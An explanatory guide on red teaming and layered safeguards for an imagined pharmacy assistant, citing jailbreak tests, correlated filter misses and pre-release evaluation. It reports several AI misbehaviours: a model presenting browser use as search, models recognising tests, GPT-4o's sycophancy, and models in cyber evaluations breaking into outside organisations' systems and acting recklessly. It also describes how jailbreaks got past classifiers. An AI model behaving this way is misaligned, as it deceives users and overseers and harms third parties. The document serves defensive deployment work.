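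Further testing showed that the design could miss harm that was apparent only from a request and its answer together, because it judged them separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a successor that reads the answer alongside the request. A check that needs very little computation screens all traffic using signals from inside the model and passes about 5.5% of it to a slower classifier. The pharmacy could save computation in the same way with two classifiers.

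In 198,000 attempts on the successor, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. They had found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. The rate fell from about 1.9 to 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, but the counts are small. At the old rate, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The successor is probably stronger, but this comparison doesn't prove it.

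The result also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic reports that the successor cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the reduction about a third. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the successor's checks use 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation's.

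Anthropic's staff produced all of these figures about their own product. The papers are still unusually useful to a deployer because they connect each test result to a change in the system. Excessive refusals led to a longer list of harmless content, and missed attacks led to a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The pharmacy can't run thousands of hours of testing, but it could add more examples of harmless content to a guard model's policy in an afternoon.

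### How Microsoft and NIST order the work

Microsoft's older guidance for deployers divides this work into four stages: map, measure, mitigate and operate. By December 2025, Microsoft's overview for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, had three stages: discover, protect and govern. A Microsoft training course still taught the four stages in March 2026. NIST's generative AI profile, a set of voluntary recommendations, uses four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Microsoft's 2026 report follows NIST's functions and adds a review before release and another round of work afterwards.

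| Task | Microsoft's four stages | Foundry's three stages | NIST's functions, as Microsoft applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who is responsible | No separate stage | No separate stage | Govern |
| Search for failures | Map | Discover | Map and measure |
| Count how often they occur | Measure | Discover | Measure |
| Add limits and filters | Mitigate | Protect | Manage |
| Watch the live application | Operate | Govern, with more discovery | Manage, with more mapping and measuring |

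The refund example fits the four stages. The tester finds the problem during mapping, and the 20 successes in 50 attempts are the measurement. The limit in the tool is the mitigation, and watching for odd refunds is part of operation. Microsoft's older guidance also tells deployers to repeat the measurement after they add a safeguard. The Foundry overview mentions measurement only before protection, so a team that followed it literally could skip the retest. But it calls for discovery both before and after deployment, which makes the path from live traffic back to testing clearer.

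The Foundry overview uses "govern" to mean tracing, monitoring and connecting to compliance tools, while a Microsoft blog post that applies NIST's functions to agents uses it to cover who is responsible for an agent's actions. The pharmacy could have excellent monitoring and still have nobody responsible for fixing the refund tool.

Microsoft's 2025 report put red teaming under mapping, while its 2026 report describes most of the red team's work under measuring. The label matters little as long as testers are free to look for problems that nobody listed in advance.

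The 2026 report illustrates the process with MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft model that generates images from text. The team tested the model without filters, then with them, added detectors for the cases that still got through, and tested again on a public benchmark. A separate review found that the model sometimes put children in images when nobody had asked for them, so the team made the filter stricter and accepted more false positives. Microsoft doesn't give the rates before and after this change, so readers can't judge whether the stricter filter was worth the extra false positives.

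### Where the cycle breaks

A finding can easily end up with no owner, because red teamers often leave the repairs to other people, as Microsoft's do. At the pharmacy, the moderation team might see nothing in the refund conversation to flag. The people who write the system prompt might add a sentence and consider the problem fixed, while the payments team might say that its tool worked correctly because it paid the amount requested. The pharmacy should give the finding to one person with the authority to change the tool, set a deadline for the repair, and decide in advance to take refunds offline if the repair isn't done by then.

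The next danger is that nobody retests the complete application. In tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens (very roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error, because the classifier was working correctly. The pharmacy could make a similar mistake if it limited its refund tool but forgot that the assistant can also issue store credit.

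Privacy restrictions can keep problems in live traffic from being turned into tests. The pharmacy's logs contain people's illnesses and medicines, and Microsoft reminds deployers that privacy law and their own commitments restrict what they may record. If the pharmacy deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't investigate a complaint that arrives after six weeks. It could keep the order number, the amount and the tool's response for longer, which would be enough to detect an overpayment but perhaps not to explain it.

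Anthropic collected harmless training examples for its classifier from contractors instead of using customers' conversations. This protects customers, but the examples may be less like what customers write. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more like real traffic could produce better classifiers.

The pharmacy could rewrite a real conversation around an invented customer before adding it to the tests. But rewriting might remove whatever caused the failure, such as a misspelt drug name or an unusual way of giving a child's age. The developers should therefore run the rewritten conversation on the version of the assistant that failed, and check that it fails again, before they delete the original.

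## Whether several safeguards multiply their protection

With its refund tool repaired, the pharmacy has several safeguards between a harmful request and any damage: a classifier on the message, the model's training to refuse, a second classifier on the answer, and limits in the tools. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear safety relies on it. It means using several safeguards so that one may stop what another lets through. Aviation safety has a similar idea, the "Swiss cheese model", in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that AI safety needs the same approach because no single technique is reliable enough.

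### The multiplication argument

The argument assumes that each safeguard stops some harmful requests, and that a harmful request that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If both assumptions hold, the share of harmful requests that gets past every safeguard is the product of the safeguards' miss rates.

Suppose the pharmacy receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and has three safeguards that each miss 10% of them. The first lets 100 through, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. Dung and Mai extend the calculation to ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten, the same as for a single safeguard, if they always fail together.

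Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the pharmacy's three safeguards share a weakness, such as a drug nickname that none of them recognises, and it lets 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests (2%) past all three. Each safeguard still misses 100 requests overall, so it misses 80 of the other 980, or about 8.2%. If the misses among those 980 are independent, 80 get past the first safeguard, 6.5 past the second and 0.5 past the third. Adding the 20 back gives the right-hand column.

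| Harmful requests that get past | Independent misses | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 26.5 |
| Three | 1 | 20.5 |
| Four | 0.1 | 20.0 |

Testing each safeguard separately would give a miss rate of 10% in both cases, so the pharmacy couldn't tell from those tests whether 1 request or 20 would get through.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the exact formula for two safeguards. The share of requests that passes both is *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when ρ is zero. In the shared-weakness example, a fairly low correlation of about 0.18 more than doubles the number of requests that pass both safeguards.

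The fourth safeguard in the table stops only one extra request every two days if it has the same weakness as the others. A much less reliable safeguard that missed half of all harmful requests, but didn't share the weakness, would cut the 20.5 requests that get through to about 10. Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to work on techniques that fail in different conditions, often ahead of more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as the rest.

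### Why safeguards miss the same requests

Two classifiers can share a weakness because their developers trained them on the same public examples or used the same list of harms. In the ExpGuard test, the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft both did badly on dangerous medical requests, so running one after the other would probably have helped very little.

Safeguards may even share a base model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes, defends and tests the code in a software project, it can introduce a flaw, miss it when defending the code and never test for it. The argument is theoretical, but it also applies to a pharmacy that uses one model to answer customers, judge the answers and write the red-team prompts.

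*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven such systems agree. Four were filters that developers use to clean web text before training a model on it, and three were guard models of similar size from different organisations. The researchers ran all seven on sentences from web pages that mention gender or regional origin. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

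Two of the guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with either of them (0.34 and 0.30). MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more with one of the filters (0.50), which is only a list of sexual words, than with Llama Guard 3.

These figures can't go into the formula above, because kappa measures all agreement, including agreement on correct answers. For example, two perfect classifiers would have a kappa of 1 and no misses.

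Each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters flagged. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, and 23% of Qwen3Guard's were for politically sensitive content. None of the four filters covers these subjects, so a fifth filter of the same type would have missed them too.

The filters also passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge flagged as toxic or demeaning, although three of the four filters are meant to catch such content. MD-Judge may have flagged many of these wrongly. Two students checked 500 of the sentences, chosen to include many disagreements, and would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged.

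Systems from different developers also tended to over-flag the same groups. All three guard models and the word list flagged sentences that mention transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mention cisgender people. If the pharmacy used a second guard model to confirm the first one's flags, the second model might repeat the first one's mistakes about transgender customers.

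### A test of seven safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, openly available model. These included a guard model, two detectors that read signals inside Vicuna, and a cautious system prompt. The researchers attacked Vicuna through each safeguard separately and then through the combinations, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs.

| Safeguards in place | Share of attacks that succeeded |
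|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Strongest of the six without the guard model | 65% |
| Those six together, estimated from separate tests | 47% |
| Those six together, measured | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

The 47% estimate is the share of requests that got past all six safeguards when each was tested separately, so it already allows for some overlap in what they block. The combined safeguards still let through 10 percentage points more. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably explains some of it, since an attack that fails by chance in any one of the six tests drops out of the estimate. Even two filters that blocked almost nothing showed a gap when combined, with an estimate of 65% and a measured rate of 72%.

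The six safeguards' failures overlapped heavily, but no pair's overlap was clearly greater than the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the overlap. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

Safeguards can therefore miss the same requests even if they share no training data, categories or base model. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 1,000 harmful requests are subtle, perhaps because they read like a nurse's question, and each safeguard misses 55% of these but only 5% of the other 900. Its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if the safeguards' errors on any given request are independent, about 17 of the subtle requests will pass all three, and almost none of the others will.

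Adding safeguards also increased false refusals. The guard model alone led to refusals of 26% of harmless requests, which the test's designers had written to resemble the harmful ones. With all seven safeguards the figure was 83%, compared with the 60% suggested by the separate tests. Security improved by one point, which could easily be chance. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the full combination answered two.

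When safeguards have the same false-positive rate, they wrongly flag fewer messages in total if their mistakes overlap than if they fail differently. If the pharmacy ran three classifiers that each wrongly flagged 1% of its 999,000 acceptable messages, it would get 9,990 false flags a day if they all flagged the same messages and nearly 30,000 if their mistakes were independent.

The models in this experiment were small and old, and most of the safeguards did almost nothing against the main attack, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a well-built product would perform. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama 2, the six safeguards together let 6.3% of attacks through, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. The best of the six alone let 5.3% through.

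The pharmacy could measure how much its safeguards' misses overlap by sending the same 1,000 known violations to all three and counting how many pass every one. A count near 20 would be very unlikely if the misses were independent. The pharmacy should also send those requests to the model with the safeguards switched off. One detector blocked 514 of 800 hostile prompts on Llama 2, but almost none of those 514 would have succeeded without it.

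### Requests aimed at known defences

The arithmetic so far treats harmful requests as random draws from a fixed supply. But a person who wants something from the pharmacy can see what it refuses and try again, and anyone who succeeds can tell others. If the drug nickname became popular on a forum and 300 of the 1,000 daily requests used it, at least 300 would get through, even with the same safeguards.

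Research that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite shows that attackers who adapt to the defences have defeated layered filters as well as single ones. A safeguard's miss rate therefore applies to a particular kind of attacker. In their own experiment, the guard model let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second involved about a thirtieth as many attempts.

### Layers that raise the cost of an attack

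Layers of safeguards that don't stop every attacker may still make attacks take more time and effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of government-led testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The Institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took them 10 minutes in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The Institute links this progress to extra layers, such as better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. But it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

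Two systems are weak evidence of a trend. The comparison also depends on what was already public, because the first system had a known vulnerability while the second required a new attack. Once someone publishes that attack, the next person may need only minutes to break the second system. The Decoder reports that the Institute later took six hours, in the same range as for the second system, to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version.

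*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak using the research non-profit's tools. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at more than $14,000. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layers because the models differ in many other ways. It also warns that a skilled attacker would probably find many more ways in.

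A jailbreak that takes hours would deter many of the pharmacy's troublemakers. Someone who wants slimming pills without a prescription is unlikely to spend seven hours on it, and a long series of failed attempts gives the pharmacy time to notice the account. But a deployer can't assume that its provider's strongest layers cover its own risks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's findings, the speaker says that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours on one model, and the Institute reports that other harmful requests are often much easier. Almost all the harmful requests the pharmacy receives are of these other kinds.

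### Layers of different kinds

Safeguards share fewer weaknesses when they depend on different things. A customer with a convincing story may get past both a classifier and the model, since both rely on what she writes, but her story doesn't affect a refund tool that looks up the price in the order record. Human review is less independent than it looks if the reviewer, such as a pharmacist, starts from the model's draft.

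Different mechanisms can still fail from a common cause. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from a disintegrating aircraft. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the aircraft's break-up disabled two more. At the pharmacy, if a software update disconnected the assistant from the order database, it might disable both the refund limit and the check on whose order it is.

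Slack, the workplace messaging service, uses several layers of safeguards for its AI features. Its guide to these "guardrails" lists explicit safety instructions in the prompt, careful selection of the material the model receives, thresholds to prevent made-up answers, filters for web addresses and content, and a check on the output's format. These add to the safety measures built into the models. The instructions and the content filters both depend on interpreting language, so one cleverly worded request might defeat both. The web address filter could still catch a phishing link, whatever led the model to write it.

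Slack administrators can set the content filters to "Maximum", "Default" or "None". "Default" covers hostile prompts, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity, and "Maximum" adds attempts to profile employees. Slack lets administrators relax the filters partly because the filters can block legitimate work, such as searches for security information. The other guardrails stay on at "None", so an administrator who finds the filters too strict can turn them off and keep the protection against phishing.

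Slack gives no figures on how well its safeguards work, and the length of its list is a poor guide to the protection against a particular harm. The web-address filter would not stop a request to name the least productive colleague, and the format check probably wouldn't either. The pharmacy should therefore count its layers separately for each harm. An overpayment has to get past two classifiers, the model's training and the limit in the tool. A subtly wrong dose may have to get past only the model's training, because neither classifier has a category for it and the answer doesn't involve the tools.

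## The argument that a tested application is a safe one

Since so little stands between a customer and a subtly wrong dose, the pharmacy might rely on testing instead. Suppose testers spend two weeks attacking the assistant, the developers repair what they find, and a final check of 3,000 messages produces no dangerous answers. The manager concludes that the assistant is safe to launch. Her argument has four premises:

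1. The testers looked for the failures that matter.
2. Because they found few failures, few remain.
3. Customers will use the same system that the testers used.
4. Somebody acted on the findings.

She needs all four because testers who search well for the wrong harm will still miss the one that matters, and a failure they find will still reach customers if nobody fixes it.

### Looking for the failures that matter

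*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teaming with the early days of content moderation on social networks. The networks first relied on their own employees' sense of what was harmful, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies likewise started red teaming while they were still working out which harms to look for, and they rarely explain publicly how they decide what counts as harm.

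The four researchers work at Microsoft, but their essay draws on their earlier studies of related work and uses no inside information about Microsoft's red teams. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies clearly knows which harms testers neglect. The comparison is plausible, especially since IMDA's multilingual exercise found biases that an English-speaking team would probably have missed, but deployers can't use it to judge how large the gap is.

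Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticize testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the application and the people around it. They would start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. At the pharmacy, the team might then decide to send every question about children's doses straight to a pharmacist. Testers who are given two weeks to break a finished assistant are unlikely to propose this.

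Majumdar and colleagues extend red teaming to seven stages, from the first idea to the product's retirement. The questions they ask in the early stages are useful under any name, but their definition is broad enough to cover most of what other people call risk management. A small company could easily hold a few critical meetings, call them red teaming, and never attack its product.

### How many failures a clean test can leave

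The manager's 3,000 clean messages are better evidence than they may look, but only for a modest claim. Assume that the messages are a random sample of what customers write, and that a pharmacist judges every answer correctly. If a share *p* of all messages leads to a dangerous answer, the chance that one message passes without incident is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* messages do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean result becomes harder to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line where it would happen only 5% of the time:

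(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a test of 3,000 messages finds no dangerous answers, the rate of dangerous answers, *p*, could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 a day at the pharmacy. The true number may be zero, but if it were 1,000 a day, about one in twenty tests of this size would still find no dangerous answers.

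| Random messages without a failure | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence | Failures a day at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last row would require three days of the pharmacy's entire traffic. One pharmacist checking one answer a minute would need about 25 years to get through all the answers.

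The pharmacy can learn much more from the same effort by sampling only the messages in which a particular harm can occur. Suppose 2,000 messages a day are about children's doses. If pharmacists check 3,000 of these, drawn at random over several days, and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is still 0.1%, but that is now at most two dangerous answers a day.

The rule doesn't work for red-team attempts, because a tester chooses messages she expects the assistant to handle badly, changes them after each answer and returns to whatever worked. If 12 of her 400 attempts succeed, the 3% applies only to her attempts. It may be far too high for customers, who mostly ask about parcels, or far too low if many of them use a phrase she never thought of. The same problem arises if all 400 attempts fail. The formula then gives 0.75%, but that isn't an upper limit on how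 often the assistant fails customers, because the tester's messages weren't sampled from theirs.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety evaluations are poor evidence of how often a model will misbehave after release, because their test prompts cover too little and don't represent ordinary use. They propose deployment simulation, in which researchers take recent conversations with an older model, delete the last answer from each, have the new model write another, and count how often the new answers show each kind of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method for a wider audience.

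OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of behaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so they might estimate a true rate of 10 in 100,000 as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. When a behaviour became much more or less common after release, their method predicted the change better than the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses for launch decisions.

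Replaying real conversations can also reveal failures that nobody thought to list. OpenAI found that its automated review would have caught "calculator hacking" before release. A model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behaviour that a test plan would be unlikely to include. The evidence is limited to this one case, since OpenAI identified no other new kind of misbehaviour in the traffic it studied.

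OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, a rate that would mean five messages a day at the pharmacy. It therefore treats simulation as an addition to red teaming, which can target rare failures directly. The pharmacy could replay its own conversations before each update, as far as its privacy promises allow, but it has none before its first launch. Public conversations are a partial substitute. When OpenAI used 100,000 of them from a collection called WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. ChatGPT's users probably resemble WildChat's users more than a pharmacy's customers would.

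### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The rule of three treats each answer as a pass or a failure, but a question that passed once might fail on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for this with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. They forecast how high the worst query's probability will be as the number of queries grows.

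Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to shares too small to appear in the test, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 pharmacy questions gets a dangerous answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest of 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 attempts, the riskiest of 100,000 once in 60, and the riskiest of a million, which is one day's traffic, once in 15. The pharmacy could therefore use a small test to anticipate dangerous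 answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and test sizes in that part of the study, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

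A factor of ten is a wide margin for the pharmacy, which might launch if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 but not if it were 1 in 100. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 is within a factor of ten of both. To avoid collecting thousands of answers to each query, the researchers in most of the experiments calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, although a real harmful answer could take many forms. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

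The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so a different sample can change them a lot. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A customer who rewords his request after every refusal breaks that assumption and also makes the rule of three invalid. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic, which would at least let a deployer notice that the mix of messages had changed.

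They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of the pharmacy's million daily messages had a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer in a day would be about 63%.

Later research has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate very small probabilities. By the rule of three, a model that answers one question safely 500 times could still have a failure rate as high as 0.6% on that question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of around 0.01% from 500 samples. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference between the two versions. A provider could do this, but a pharmacy that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to those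 signals. Even with a precise figure for one question, the pharmacy would still have to find out which questions its customers ask.

### Whether customers get the system that testers saw

A test result applies only to the version of the application that was tested. Regression tests detect old failures that return after a change, but the change can also cause new ones. Majumdar and colleagues add that real users behave in ways developers didn't expect, and that performance drifts as the world changes after a model is trained. They say many organisations monitor basic technical metrics and miss gradual changes that affect safety.

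Even on launch day, the test copy may differ from the live product. OpenAI measured this difference by simulating models it had already released, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused a large part of the method's error, especially in the worst cases, and changes in what users asked caused less.

Tools are particularly hard to copy. For a test of coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, the simulated sessions passed for real ones only 11.6% of the time. Once the model had the project's files and records of past tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pharmacy's test copy, with its invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money, is probably closer to the first simulation. If its records contain only twenty simple orders, testers will never see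 how the assistant handles a parcel that the courier split in two.

Models can also recognise some tests. GPT-5.2 labelled real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and simulated ones 5.1% of the time, but it labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost every time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too good even if the test copy is perfect. These figures show only that the model could tell traditional evaluations from real conversations when asked. The traditional evaluations were also mostly artificial tasks, such as programming exercises, which may be easier to recognise than a pharmacist posing as a worried parent.

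A mismatch between the tested and deployed systems can also make an application look less safe than it is. If testers switched off the filters to examine the model, the failure rate they measured should not be quoted as the product's.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, despite a warning from its own testers. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

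OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Its results on the company's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

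OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the figures were good and users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

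The users' approval was weak evidence of safety, because a sycophantic model is good at getting approval. Users' preferences may also have helped cause the problem, since the update added a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A pharmacy that judged its assistant by customer ratings could make the same mistake, since a customer with chest pains may prefer to be told not to worry.

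By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures look good and the evidence is a tester's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

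The account is candid, but OpenAI wrote it within a week of the rollback, when it already knew which warning had mattered. It doesn't include how often expert testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong. If they say so about most updates, a company that stopped each time would release very little. A team can turn the feeling into a quick test. If a pharmacist finds the assistant too reassuring, the team could write 50 messages in which customers propose something unwise, and compare how often the old and new versions go along with it. That might take an afternoon, and the manager would have test results to consider as well as the pharmacist's impression.

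### Tests that cause harm themselves

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies acknowledged that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, had noticed.

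Meta reported a similar breach in August. Its spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular confirmed that this was the same problem and said the model had not broken out of a sealed environment.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but revised that judgement after a longer investigation. It now believes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and acted recklessly in pursuit of their task. It also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Despite its large testing programme, the company had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of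 reality and had no solution within the permitted systems.

The pharmacy's assistant is much less capable of breaking into anything and has no instructions to try. But a tester who believes the refund tool is fake will push it as hard as possible, and if it is connected to the real payment system, it will pay out real money. The test copy could also email real customers. Before testing starts, a developer should try to reach the payment system and an outside address from inside the copy, and confirm that both attempts fail. Someone should also watch the logs during the test, because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity themselves.

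### Reassurance and what testers claim

Critics argue that red teaming often does more for a company's reputation than for its users. Gillespie and colleagues describe it as a way to reassure the public, governments and investors. Companies mention it when they announce products, as OpenAI did on the launch page for its video generator Sora. The US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, would have required developers of high-risk models to share their red-team results with the government. Yet outsiders can rarely see who did the testing or what they looked for, and staff who disagree with a launch may have signed agreements that stop them from saying so. Gillespie and colleagues also say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find are fixed, and Feffer and colleagues had noticed the same thing in the public reports they studied.

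Majumdar and colleagues likewise write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process to track findings, repair them and check the repairs. But they also defend the method against people who expect too much of it. They call it a small part of a larger set of tools, and compare it to the acceptance tests that software companies run before handing over a product, which nobody expects to reveal every fault. Microsoft's red team also presents its job as finding risks, which other teams then measure and repair. On this view, it is unfair to blame red teaming for failing to certify that an application is safe, because it was never meant to do that.

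The reply defends the testers well. A failure they can reproduce is a fact about the product, and the pharmacy is better off knowing that its refund tool pays $60 for a $20 parcel. The reply is a much weaker defence of a company that puts "red-teamed" in an announcement, since readers will take the word as a promise of safety. The company can't benefit from that impression and then say, after an accident, that testing was never supposed to guarantee anything.

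One way to tell the two uses of testing apart is to ask what result would have stopped the launch. If the pharmacy's manager had already booked the advertising and no finding could have changed the launch date, the testing mainly gave the pharmacy a claim to advertise.

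## The argument that a filter is enough

Most testing happens before launch, while a filter checks every message afterwards, so a manager who doubts testing may reasonably prefer to rely on the filter. It acts at the moment when harm would otherwise happen, at any hour of the day. Developers can add a rule within hours of discovering a problem. Each check costs very little, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free.

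To conclude that the filter is enough, she has to assume four things:

1. The harm shows in the text of a message.
2. It falls under one of the filter's categories.
3. A flag leads to a fitting response.
4. Blocking does little harm of its own.

All four are true of a customer who asks outright for a prescription drug without a prescription. His words show what he wants, the pharmacy's policy prohibits it, and a refusal denies him nothing he is entitled to. For requests like his, a filter with a decent classifier does most of what the manager hopes it will do.

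### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Suppose a customer writes on Monday that he has seen no point in going on since his wife died. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks for his repeat prescription a week early. A classifier that reads only Thursday's message has nothing to flag, because someone about to go on holiday would write the same thing.

The model itself can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". Over a long exchange, parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might give a crisis line number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be.

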